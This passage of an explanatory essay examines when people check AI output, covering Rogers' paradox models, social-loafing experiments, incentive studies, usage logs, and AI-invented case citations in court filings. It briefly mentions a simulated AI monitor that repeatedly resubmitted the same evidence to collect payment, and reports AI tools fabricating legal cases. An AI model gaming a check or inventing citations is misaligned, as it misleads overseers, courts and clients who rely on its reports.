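The supplier's finances also change, so an answer that was right last year may be wrong now. In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers studied what happens when people in a changing world can either find out the truth themselves or copy someone else. Le (2026) gives a compact version in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*.

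Being right is worth 1. Finding out for yourself costs 0.3 and always works, so it earns 0.7. Copying a random person from the previous period is free, but it works only if that person was right and the truth hasn't changed since. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a change in each period. If *r* is the share of people who find out for themselves and *u* is the chance of a change, copiers are right with probability

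(1 − *u*)*r* / (1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*)).

| Share who find out for themselves | Copiers earn | Others earn |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 12% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The first copiers do very well because almost everyone they copy is right. More people therefore copy, and copies of copies go out of date. Copying stops spreading when only about 12% of people still find out for themselves. At that point everyone earns 0.70, the same as if nobody could copy, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*.

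Copiers are then wrong 30% of the time, which is the cost of finding out divided by the loss from being wrong, as in the large group of analysts. If the chance of a change falls from 5% to 1%, copiers are still wrong 30% of the time, because only about 2% of people find out for themselves.

### Adding an AI that learns from everyone

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulated 1,000 people to test whether an AI system trained on what everybody has written is a better source than one random person. At each step, there was a 1% chance that the best way to behave would change. People who tried to find it alone succeeded about 63% of the time after a penalty, while copying another person or asking the AI carried no penalty. People who behaved in the best way were more likely to survive, and newcomers adopted the survivors'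 way of learning. After each step, the AI became exactly as accurate as the average person.

The population's average level of understanding settled at about 0.58, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. Making the AI easier to learn from or more reliable than another person didn't change this. An AI that only reflects what people know gets worse as fewer people learn things for themselves.

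Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better alone greatly reduced reliance on it but left the average unchanged. Letting people override the AI raised the average. They asked the AI first, could tell whether its answer worked, and learned for themselves if it didn't. The gain was smaller when the world changed very quickly.

Updating the AI more often helped only up to a point, although very rare updates did harm, especially in a fast-changing world. An AI that could learn directly from the world raised the average a great deal if its learning was reliable and took few resources. If the learning took few resources but was often wrong, the average fell unless people overrode the AI's mistakes.

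In another version, each use of the AI cut a person's ability to learn alone by 10%, leaving 35% after ten uses. Even with overriding, the average was lower than it was without this loss of skill. It recovered when people could also learn from other people, which took more effort but did not damage their skills.

Overriding succeeds in the simulation on the generous assumption that people learn at no cost whether the AI's answer works. Le's model adds a cost for checking. Suppose that finding out from scratch costs 0.3, as before, and checking an AI answer costs 0.05. When the AI is right 70% of the time, someone who checks spends 0.05 every time and another 0.3 in the 30% of cases where the answer is wrong, and so earns 0.86 on average instead of 0.70. Checking spreads until the AI is right 93% of the time and everyone earns 0.93 on average, including those who still accept answers unchecked.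 But if a check costs more than 0.21, checking is no longer worthwhile and the paradox returns.

The strict paradox also depends on everyone having the same cost of learning alone. Le considers people whose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, with an AI that writes 30% of its own training text. The AI is then right 81% of the time, and the average person earns 0.84, compared with 0.70 without it. People with the highest costs gain the most.

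Le has not tested these predictions about people's choices on real users, but did show that language models can pass on outdated facts. In the experiment, each generation of a small model learned where 2,000 fictional people lived from text that was 30% up to date and 70% written by the previous generation. When nobody moved, later generations named the right city for 65% of people and never gave an outdated one. When 40% of people moved between generations, the models were right for 28% and named a former city for 21%. A model trained entirely on current text was right for about 53%.

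Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, report a larger gain in a follow-up to the simulation by Collins and colleagues. They added three AI systems trained on different groups of people and a coordinator that directed each person to the best available source. Average understanding rose from 0.578 to 0.926. But the coordinator tracks how well each person and AI system is likely to do. In the analysts' case, it could know that only if someone had been checking their answers.

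## Do people check less when they believe others are checking?

The models are based on the assumption that people check less when they expect someone else to do it. The volunteering experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues couldn't settle this because it didn't control what workers expected of their teammates. Other researchers have controlled these expectations by telling some people that they are working alone and others that they are not.

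### Reading headlines in company

*Perceived Social Presence Reduces Fact-Checking* (Jun, Meng and Johar, 2017) is the most direct test. It reports eight experiments with 175 to 385 participants each, according to Medical Xpress (2017). In one that Columbia Business School describes, people read 36 statements presented as news headlines, including a claim that scientists had declared the Great Barrier Reef dead. They could mark each one true or false, or flag it for fact-checking. Half saw only their own username at the side of the screen, while the other half saw the usernames of 102 people who were supposedly logged on at the same time.

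Across the eight experiments, people who thought they were in a group flagged 35% fewer statements. Thinking they were in a group seemed to affect how often they wanted a claim checked, but not how much they believed it.

Jun, Meng and Johar considered three explanations. People might free-ride, expecting others to catch the false headlines. They might follow a social norm of taking others at their word. Or a crowd might make them feel safe, as a herd does for an animal, and so lower their guard in general. The evidence mostly favoured the herd explanation. In one experiment, flagging still fell even though participants knew they would work and earn money independently. Columbia Business School's *Fake news finds fertile ground online* adds that nothing in the data directly shows people relying on others to spot errors.

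Information Today Europe's *Fact checking and group think* reports that participants flagged less even after hearing that the usernames might belong to people who had finished the task weeks earlier. So the effect doesn't depend on others doing the task at the same time. Participants could still have been free-riding, though, because the earlier participants could already have flagged the false headlines.

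Putting people in a group on alert made them check more, as we would expect if a crowd lowers their guard. Reminding them of their duties and obligations outside the task roughly doubled how often they flagged statements. When people believed the group would see their flags, they flagged 18% of statements, compared with 11% when they believed their flags were anonymous. Johar says that people who were accountable in this way checked as much in social settings as in traditional ones.

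Another experiment, with 371 participants, compared a news site with posts designed to look like Facebook's. On the news site, people flagged less when they saw other usernames. On the Facebook version, they flagged less whether or not they saw any names, apparently because the format alone made them feel that others were present. The effect may be weaker in an AI system's chat window, which usually shows no other users, but nobody seems to have tested this. Pacific Standard's *Why Facebook Is Fertile Ground for Fake News* reports that participants greatly underestimated how much the presence of others would sway them, so a survey might not detect the effect.

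No one seems to have independently replicated the eight experiments, which is a weakness for a result that one team obtained on simulated websites. Flagging is also a limited measure, because it shows that someone wanted a claim checked but not how much work they would have put into checking it.

*Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 university students who used AI models for three assignments alone and three in teams. "I did not verify the outputs" made up 7.4% of the answers about individual work and 32.6% of those about team work. Running tests on AI-written code fell from 33.2% in individual work to 13.8% in team work.

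Much of the change in these figures may have nothing to do with teammates. The share of students who said they hadn't used an AI model rose from 12.9% to 33.7%, and those students had nothing to verify. The first team assignment also involved no coding, so there was no code to test. Nizamani and colleagues report that verification stayed below its level in individual work in the two later team assignments, which did involve coding. But the data are self-reported, and the survey didn't ask whether students expected a teammate to do the checking.

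### What a second checker adds

Some organisations have two people do the same check, such as two radiologists reading the same mammogram or two nurses working out the same dose. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, explains the arithmetic behind this. If one inspector finds 70% of faults, a second who is equally good and independent finds 70% of the remaining 30%, so together they find 91%. A third would raise the total to 97.3%. The 50 analysts' AI system is wrong 10% of the time, so one check of this quality would leave an error rate of 3%, and two independent checks would leave 0.9%.

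A second inspector adds less if they look less carefully because somebody has already looked. This is *social loafing*, which means making less effort on a task in a group than one would make alone. Suppose the first inspector finds 70% of faults, and loafing cuts the second inspector's chance of finding a missed fault from 70% to 30%. The second check then adds 9 percentage points instead of 21, and the pair finds 79% of faults.

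Two equally diligent inspectors can also miss the same faults. Suppose a fifth of the faults are too faint for anybody to see and each inspector finds 87.5% of the rest. Each still finds 70% alone, but together they again find only 79%. More effort doesn't remove these correlated errors.

Loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person. Cymek describes two studies in which people monitored an automated chemical plant and could cross-check the automation's decisions. People working in pairs cross-checked less than people working alone. In one of the studies, the number of decisions that at least one partner cross-checked did not differ significantly from the number that one person checked alone. If someone working alone checks half of the decisions, two people who choose independently would each have to drop to about 29% to cover only half between them.

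Two aviation studies found that two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The studies didn't measure effort, so it is only a guess that team members tried less hard because they had a partner.

### Does the second checker see the first result?

In the chemical plant, both partners worked at the same time. When one person checks after another, earlier research suggests that it matters whether the second can see the first's result and how reliable the first has been. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after an unreliable one. In a test of copper components, second inspectors did equally well whether or not they had been told that their partner was very experienced. The partner had found only 66% of the flaws, and the second inspectors could see this for themselves.

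Cymek compared the arrangements in two image-inspection experiments. Participants searched 320 blurred pictures, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden in the noise, while ignoring the letter F. A tenth of the pictures contained an E. Participants sharpened a small area at a time with the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of each picture they searched and for how long. Some worked alone. Others believed they were the first or second member of a team, but the computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined the partners' results afterwards.

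In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors worked without seeing their partner's marks. In the second, with 57, they saw marks that supposedly came from their partner, but Cymek had scripted them to be perfect for the first three quarters of the session and to miss every target in the last. Each quarter contained nine targets. The table gives the averages.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Team |
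|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found per quarter | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Marks visible: seconds per picture | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Marks visible: targets found in last quarter | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Cymek found no sign of loafing among the blind inspectors. They searched as long and as thoroughly as people working alone, and the teams found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together have found about 64%. The teams did slightly better because their members each found a few more targets, but that difference could be due to chance.

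When second inspectors could see marks, they spent 21% less time on each picture than the first inspectors did, but only 8% less than people working alone. The 8% difference could be chance, so Cymek doesn't count it as loafing. With about 20 people in each group, the experiments could reliably detect only large differences between groups, so either could have missed moderate loafing. In an earlier study using the same method, second inspectors who had other tasks to do at the same time checked substantially less. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload makes people more willing to rely on a partner.

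The first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their marks, tended to work harder than people who worked alone, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. As with visible flags in the headline experiments, people checked more when others could see their work, but their searches were shorter when they could see a reliable partner's work.

Teams still outperformed individuals in both of Cymek's experiments and in the earlier multitasking studies, even when the second inspector saw the first result. In the last quarter of the second experiment, teams found 67% of the targets and individuals found 36%. Teams also raised more false alarms in total, although second inspectors who saw marks raised very few. Studies of real mammograms are less encouraging. Some found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, another found no difference, and another found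 that false alarms outweighed the extra detections. One study compared second readers who could see the first reader's result with those who could not, and found a marginal advantage for the blind readers, with slightly more false alarms.

### Checking after a machine

The first checker can also be a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone. The others saw marks from a robot arm that they believed had inspected each board first. The researchers had scripted these marks to be perfect for the first three quarters of the session and to miss five of 24 defects in the last quarter.

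Both groups searched about the same area for about the same time and said they had tried hard. But people working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Cymek and colleagues think the second group searched as much but paid less attention. Measuring checking by the time people spent on it would have missed the difference.

The robot still helped. If participants left its correct marks alone, they and the robot together found about 93% of the defects in the last quarter, while people working alone found about 80% over the whole session. If participants had been as attentive as people working alone, the total would have been about 97%. The experiment can't show whether participants were loafing or had simply learned to trust the robot, because they had just seen it mark 72 defects out of 72 and might reasonably have expected to find nothing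 more. The result also rests on only five defects, and Cymek and colleagues recommend a replication with more people.

### How large are these effects?

The volunteer's dilemma predicts a much steeper fall in checking when a group is large and findings reach everybody. In the running example, an analyst with no colleagues always checks. The table compares the predicted fall with the changes in the experiments.

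| Situation | Change compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Flagging headlines beside 102 other usernames (Jun, Meng and Johar) | 35% fewer flags |
| Inspecting after a person whose marks are visible (Cymek) | 8% less time, possibly chance |
| Inspecting after a robot (Cymek and colleagues) | Similar time, 22% fewer of the missed defects found |
| Predicted for one colleague | 20% fewer checks |
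| Predicted for 102 colleagues | 98% fewer checks |

For pairs, the measured changes are in the same range as the predicted 20%, but this is partly luck, because that figure depends on the cost and loss chosen for the example. For large groups, the predicted fall is far too steep. The model also gets the smaller effects wrong. It predicts no fall in checking when nobody's findings reach anyone else and everyone earns money separately, but Jun, Meng and Johar still found one. People seem to check less around others even when they can't rely on those others' checking.

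The order of work is also a problem for the theory. If the second checker can see whether the first has done the job, a self-interested first checker would leave it undone, knowing that the second would then find it worth doing. Cymek's first inspectors tended to do the opposite. But her participants received 20 euros however many targets they found, so they lost no money by missing one, and the model's incentives were mostly absent.

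### Does paying people make them check more?

If people skip checks because checking isn't worth it to them, they should check more when they are paid for each check (which lowers *c*) or for each correct answer (which raises *L*).

In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) tested whether paying people for correct answers makes them check more. They asked 662 Americans to judge whether 18 news items were true, and some could press a button to learn the answer, up to nine times. People with the button judged 72% of the items correctly, compared with 54% for people who had neither the button nor a bonus. A bonus of 20 cents for each right answer did not increase checking, as people checked 40.1% of items without it and 38.8% with it. A follow-up with a one-dollar bonus also found no significant increase.

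Bodishtianu and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the theory that people seek information when it is valuable to them. However, participants had only nine presses for 18 items, so nobody could check more than half of them. The average participant already used about seven presses, which left little room for a bonus to increase checking. The limit can't explain why people left about two free checks unused, even when each could have earned them money.

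People also checked less when they had seen a claim before. In a later session, 111 participants judged nine items they had seen about 16 months earlier and nine new ones. Repetition cut checking by about 15 percentage points. Bodishtianu and colleagues attribute this to limited attention, since a familiar claim feels as though it needs no checking. But participants had been told at the end of the first session which items were true, so some may have remembered the answers.

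Rewarding people for checking worked better than rewarding them for correct judgments in an experiment with 1,421 people. In *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) taught people to search for the origin of an image and then showed them news posts, half of which used a real picture in a misleading context. Some participants earned money or a badge for running the search, and others earned the same for judging the post correctly.

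Paying people to run the search raised their stated intention to do so in future from 3.9 to 4.3 on a five-point scale, and the difference lasted a week. It also made them slightly better at telling accurate posts from misleading ones during the session. Rewards for correct judgements didn't significantly raise the intention to check, but a week later the people who had received them were better at judging posts than those who had received no reward. Stating an intention to search is easier than searching, so the effect on actual checking could be smaller.

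Experiments with AI advice give similar results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rating AI output were right 67.3% of the time without an accuracy bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus didn't reduce their over-reliance on AI assistance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), however, having money at stake led participants to ask for AI advice less often and answer correctly more often.

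*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports the largest change. A bonus for solving a task oneself cut a measure of reliance on AI advice from 0.505 to 0.130. But some participants chose to "solve" the task, copied the AI system's recommendation and collected the bonus. Others said they did this when they already agreed with the system. So paying people to check can produce something that only looks like a check, much as the paid monitor in the simulation by Chen and colleagues repeatedly submitted the same evidence.

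### Telling people that an answer has already been checked

The most direct test of free-riding on verification would tell people that others had already verified an AI system's answer, then measure whether they checked it themselves. No published experiment seems to have done this. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) proposes but does not run a related experiment, in which people would read discussions of AI claims with high or low apparent popularity. It predicts that apparent popularity would make readers less inclined to look for evidence.

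*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) comes close to testing this question. Participants made decisions with AI advice, and some also saw other people's opinions. These second opinions reduced reliance on the AI system, especially when the other people disagreed with it. This suggests that hearing others disagree can make people more critical of an AI answer. However, participants had no reason to think that any of the people giving opinions had checked the AI's advice.

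*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes students at a UK university who received AI-generated study materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". A named tutor had checked every item against the course documents before release. In interviews and feedback, 36 students said the label was a reason to use the materials, but that they still scrutinised them. The study didn't measure how much they checked, and no group received the same materials without the label. The verifier was also a tutor the students knew and could hold responsible, which is a stronger reason for trust than the word of an unknown fellow user.

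A fall in checking after such a message could be reasonable. Suppose a check catches 70% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and the AI system's claim about the supplier has a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone checks it. If one colleague has checked and found nothing, the chance falls to 3.2%, and another check is worth 2.3 to an analyst, slightly more than its cost of 2. If two colleagues have checked independently and found nothing, the chance is about 1%, and a third check is worth only 0.7. So the analyst should still check after hearing of one clean check, but not after hearing of two.

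Researchers could vary the number of earlier checks and compare people's behaviour with this benchmark. They could also tell some participants that the second checker had seen the first checker's result. A careful analyst would then give the second check less weight and might still find a third worthwhile.

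## How often do people check what AI tells them?

Laboratory experiments can show that people check less when others are present, but not how much they check in ordinary life. Logs of behaviour are a better measure of everyday checking, but they record only what people did. Surveys also record people's reasons, though people may misremember or describe themselves too favourably. The reasons matter because someone who leaves an AI answer unchecked may be relying on other people, trusting the model, or correctly judging that a check isn't worth the effort.

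### Opening the sources behind a search summary

Google puts an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced a summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary, and on an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

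People went straight from a search page with an AI summary to one of the listed pages about 9% of the time. Some of them probably wanted to read more, not to check the summary. But Pew counted only the next page each person visited, so it missed anyone who checked by searching again in different words or by opening a source later.

Pew also couldn't see the pages people saw. It reran each search in April, so some people may have seen a different summary or none. Summaries also appear more often for some kinds of search. Searches that began with a question word produced one 60% of the time, compared with 8% for searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop wants to visit its site, while someone who asks when it closes may need only the answer. Part of the gap in click rates, 8% with a summary and 15% without, would therefore probably exist without AI. *Investigating Click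 Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures, along with statistical models that account for features of the search and each person's habits. It cautions that the data can't show that summaries cause people to click less.

People reading a summary can't see its other readers, so they probably aren't relying on those readers to check it. They may be relying on the people who wrote and edited the cited pages. Wikipedia is among the most cited sources, and its editors check facts in the articles, but not in Google's summaries of them.

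Low stakes could also explain much of the behaviour. If opening a source and finding the right passage takes a minute and one summary in ten is wrong, checking is worthwhile only when an error would waste more than ten minutes of the reader's time, and for many searches it wouldn't. Pew's figures can't separate low stakes from trust in the summary, but its data might, because Pew also recorded the search terms. If people opened sources just as rarely for questions about medicine doses as for questions about film stars, low stakes would be a poor explanation.

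### Checking inside a conversation

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* tracks signs of checking in conversations with the company's model, Claude. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analysed nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations from January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude made an *artifact*, a finished product such as a document or a piece of code. Users in these conversations were more careful about what they asked for; for example, the share who clarified their goal was 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations. But the share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, and the share who asked Claude to explain its reasoning was 3.1 points lower.

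The Decoder concludes that people check less when the output looks more polished. That may be right, but conversations with and without artifacts differ in other ways. Someone who asks for a program can run it, which is a better check than asking Claude about it and may leave no trace in the conversation. Someone who asks for a document may plan to send it to a colleague and expect the colleague to catch any mistakes. That would be free-riding if the colleague checks it and mistaken trust if not, but the conversation log ends before the document reaches anyone else.

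### What people say they do

In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, 129 participants in Claude Academy, the company's education programme, said they usually checked answers against something outside the conversation, which a conversation log wouldn't capture. The biggest barrier was a lack of expertise in the subject. Checking takes more work for people without that expertise because they would have to learn the subject first, so not checking doesn't necessarily mean they trust the answer or are leaving the check to others. People who sign up to learn about AI are probably more careful than the average user.

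Few of the students surveyed by Nizamani and colleagues said they hadn't verified AI output when working alone. Readers of Google's AI summaries opened a cited source on only 1% of visits. Much of this difference must come from the tasks, since the students had to hand in their work. But people also tend to overstate habits they think they should have.

Surveys are better than logs for learning why people don't check. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents, for example, thought the stakes were too low to bother checking. But the survey didn't measure how often people who gave a particular reason actually skipped a check.

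### Why similar workers check so differently

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) works out when a worker who knows exactly how reliable an AI system is should check its output. In its model, the worker can do a task by hand or give it to the system and either accept or check the result. More effort spent on checking finds more errors, but each extra bit of effort finds fewer than the last. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

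In the paper's main example, the AI system gets 65% of tasks right and the worker gets 75% right. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, so succeeding instead of failing is worth 14. Using the system subtracts nothing from the worker's payoff, and checking with full effort subtracts 1. Workers differ in how much effort a task takes them by hand and in how good they are at finding the system's errors. The table applies the paper's formulas to four workers.

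| Worker | Cost of a task by hand | AI errors found at full effort | Best choice | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40% | By hand | 75% |
| B | 1 | 42% | AI, then a check at about three quarters of full effort | 74% |
| C | 1.35 | 23% | By hand | 75% |
| D | 1.5 | 23% | AI, no check | 65% |

Workers A and B are almost equally good at finding errors, but A does every task by hand, while B gives every task to the AI system and checks each result. The switch from working by hand to using the system is sudden because all tasks are alike in the model, so if using the system is even slightly better on one task, it is better on all of them. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if each additional task is more awkward to hand over than the last.

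The share of tasks done right is nearly the same for A and B, because B's checks add about nine percentage points to the AI's 65%. It differs a lot between C and D, who are equally poor at checking. After subtracting effort, a task done by hand is worth 3.15 to C and 3.0 to D, while an unchecked AI answer is worth 3.1 to either of them. So C works by hand, while D gives every task to the AI. D doesn't check the answers because each unit of checking effort would subtract 1 and add at most 0.95.

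D gains only 0.1 per task from this choice, while D's employer loses 2.15. In the example, a right result is worth 26 more to the employer than a wrong one, and the employer also bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. If the AI system improves from 65% right to 70%, C also stops working by hand and doesn't check, and C's share of correct tasks falls from 75% to 70%.

Nobody else checks in this model and D knows how accurate the system is, so D is neither free-riding nor trusting it too much. But if C wrongly believed that the current system was right 70% of the time, C would also hand over every task unchecked. A manager who saw only the unchecked work couldn't tell whether a worker had misjudged the system or made the best choice for themselves without asking what each worker believed about the system's accuracy.

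### A clinician with an AI system's diagnosis

Huang and colleagues show how the model could be applied to real data, using an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. They look at one clinician and 38 cases, and count a case as right only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 cases right alone, and the AI system got 14 right. After seeing the AI system's predictions, the clinician got 15 right and took about a third less time than alone.

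From these figures, Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the system's errors. They assume that the clinician never replaced a right answer from the system with a wrong one. If that happened, the true share is higher. With only 38 cases, the difference between 17 and 15 could also be due to chance.

This kind of data can rule out free-riding, because no colleague was checking the same diagnosis. It also records time and accuracy, so we can ask whether saving time was worth it. Huang and colleagues calculate that the clinician's checking effort makes sense only if a correct diagnosis is worth about 27 times the effort of reading one case. But at that value, the clinician would have done better to ignore the AI system and read every case alone. This suggests that the clinician trusted the system too much, though Huang and colleagues offer the calculation as an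 illustration, not a test of the model. In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the students who worked after a robot also had no human partner to rely on, and they missed more errors than people working alone.

### Invented cases in court filings

The person who wrote a court filing, any supervising lawyer, the opposing side and the judge all have a duty or a reason to check its citations. The check is also easy, because a citation gives a volume and page number, and anyone can look there to see whether the case is there.

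The problem became widely known in 2023, when a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a public database that now tracks such decisions worldwide. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started it in 2025. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

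Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody relied on invented material, apart from a few in which a court discussed unconfirmed AI use. The database therefore leaves out invented citations that lawyers caught before filing, that nobody noticed afterwards, or that no judge wrote about. The count goes up if lawyers check less, but also if judges check more. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period, so the count can't be turned into a rate of checking. Charlotin thinks the number is small, all things considered.

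Coverage also varies between countries and is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. In the United Kingdom, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had counted 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones. About 60% of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They have no supervising lawyer, and many have no subscription to a legal database.

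The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. Part of the fall may disappear, though, because cases can take a long time to reach the database. Subtracting the 2026 cases, including 117 so far for the fourth quarter, from the database's total leaves 944 from before 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in the last days of 2025, so Charlotin seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then. Only 86 late additions would bring the third quarter of 2026 up to the level of the first.

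### A citation that got past six people

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a former couple disputed custody of a dog named Kyra. The woman's side relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 ruling by the California Supreme Court. No such case exists, and the volume and page number in the citation lead to a criminal appeal. The table traces the citation.

| Person | What they did with it |
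|---|---|
| A blogger | Called it a "watershed" ruling in a Reddit article about pet custody |
| A paralegal friend of the woman | Sent her the article |
| The woman | Cited it in her declaration to the court |
| Her lawyer, who was also her cousin | Cited it in a letter to the other side |
| The man's lawyer | Replied without questioning it, then included it in a draft of the court's order |
| The court commissioner hearing the case | Signed the order |

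The order also cited a second invented case, *Marriage of Teegarden*. The man's side pointed out that neither existed only when it was trying to revive a failed appeal, at least 11 months after the hearing. The woman's lawyer insisted that both were real and supplied further details about *Twigg*, including a date, which were also invented. When the Court of Appeal demanded a copy of the decision, she admitted that it didn't exist. The court ordered her to pay $5,000. It left the order about the dog in place because the man's own lawyer had drafted it. (Nobody established who or what invented *Twigg*. The court thought that *Teegarden* had apparently come from AI, and the woman's lawyer conceded that she might have used AI tools for some of the details.)

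The lawyer's explanation is an unusually clear example of someone relying on a check that nobody had made. She said she had assumed that citations in the official court record "had already been vetted and could be relied upon as accurate". But her own side had put *Twigg* into that record. The citation had gone from her letter and her client's declaration into the opposing lawyer's draft and then the signed order, where it looked like independent confirmation.

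Her explanation covers only part of what happened. When she first cited the case, no court had accepted it, and she said she had believed the article. She kept defending the case even after the other side told her it was invented. If she had been relying only on other people's checks, that warning should have made her look it up. Trust in the source seems to have mattered as much as trust in the court. She also gave her explanation only after the court had asked her for the decision.

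The man's lawyer had the most to gain from checking the citations, because the invented cases were the only authority for the order against her client. The court did not explain why she never checked them. The commissioner's mistake is easier to understand, because the losing side has more reason than anyone to object to a bad citation. When that side's lawyer puts a citation in a draft order, a judge may well assume it is sound. Four people who each independently looked up half of all citations would miss only one invented citation in 16, but they would miss many more if they took each other's silence for approval.

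### When the judge signs a lawyer's draft

Courts often ask one side to draft the order, and this has let invented cases into at least one signed order. Justice Land (2026), in *Payne v. State*, describes a Georgia murder case in which a prosecutor opposed a new trial with a brief that cited non-existent cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the trial judge signed the order as drafted, with the false citations, and that the defence lawyer told the state's Supreme Court he hadn't noticed them. That court cancelled the order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

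At least two other trial orders in Georgia had the same problem. Judge Watkins (2025) dealt with one in the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, and Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports another, which the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted. A reader would naturally take the judge's signature on such an order as evidence that somebody had read the authorities it cited.

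Sometimes judges catch the error. In the California case *Noland*, the appeals court found the invented citations itself and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay $10,000. WisBlawg (2025) reports that the court refused to award legal fees to the opposing side, which had apparently learned of the problem only from the judges. The opposing lawyers may have been relying on the judges to check, or they may have assumed that no lawyer would cite a case without reading it, and the outcome doesn't show which.

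For the lawyer who files the document, skipping the check was hard to justify when invented citations were common. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that AI tools made for legal research still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Suppose one answer in six contains an invented case, looking it up takes $25 of the lawyer's time, and being caught costs $5,000. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 3%, even ignoring the harm to the client. If only one answer in 100 contains an invented case, that chance has to be above 50%. As the tools improve, skipping the check may therefore be in the lawyer's own interest, although the other side and the court still bear part of the loss when the lawyer is wrong.

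## What do copied citations show about unchecked reuse?

The California court could trace *Marriage of Twigg* from a Reddit article to a signed order because everyone who repeated the citation did so in writing. Scholarly papers leave the same kind of trail on a much larger scale. Each paper lists its sources, the lists stay public for decades, and databases record which papers cite which.

Citation is a good test of free-riding. An author can save the time it takes to look up a source by trusting an earlier paper that cites it. An author who copies a citation also copies any mistake in it, and the repeated mistake stays in print, where others can count it.

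### Counting identical misprints

*Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) used misprints to estimate how many of the people who cite a paper have consulted it. Its example was a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless with about 4,300 citations, 196 of which had the wrong volume, page number or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

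There are about 10,000 ways to misprint a four-digit page number, so two authors should hardly ever make the same mistake independently. An author who repeats a misprint therefore probably copied the reference from an earlier paper. Of the 196 misprints, 45 were first appearances and 151 were repeats. If the 45 authors who made new mistakes had all looked at the original, 23% of these 196 citers would be readers.

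That assumption is too generous, because people also make new mistakes while copying. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) gives a better reason for the same figure. Each new misprint was copied about 3.4 times on average (151/45). Authors who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should be copied about as often as wrong ones. Each reference taken from the original then accounts for 4.4 references in print, itself and its 3.4 copies, so the share taken from the original is 1/4.4, or again 23%.

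Their full model makes two further corrections. Each new author finds the 1973 paper through an earlier paper that cites it, consults the original with probability *R*, and otherwise copies the reference. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with a small probability *M*, about 1% here. If *D* is the number of different misprints, *T* the total number and *N* the number of citations, then

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*),

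which gives 22%. The formula assumes that copying has gone on long enough for the share of wrong references to settle. Allowing for the fact that it hadn't lowers the estimate to 17%.

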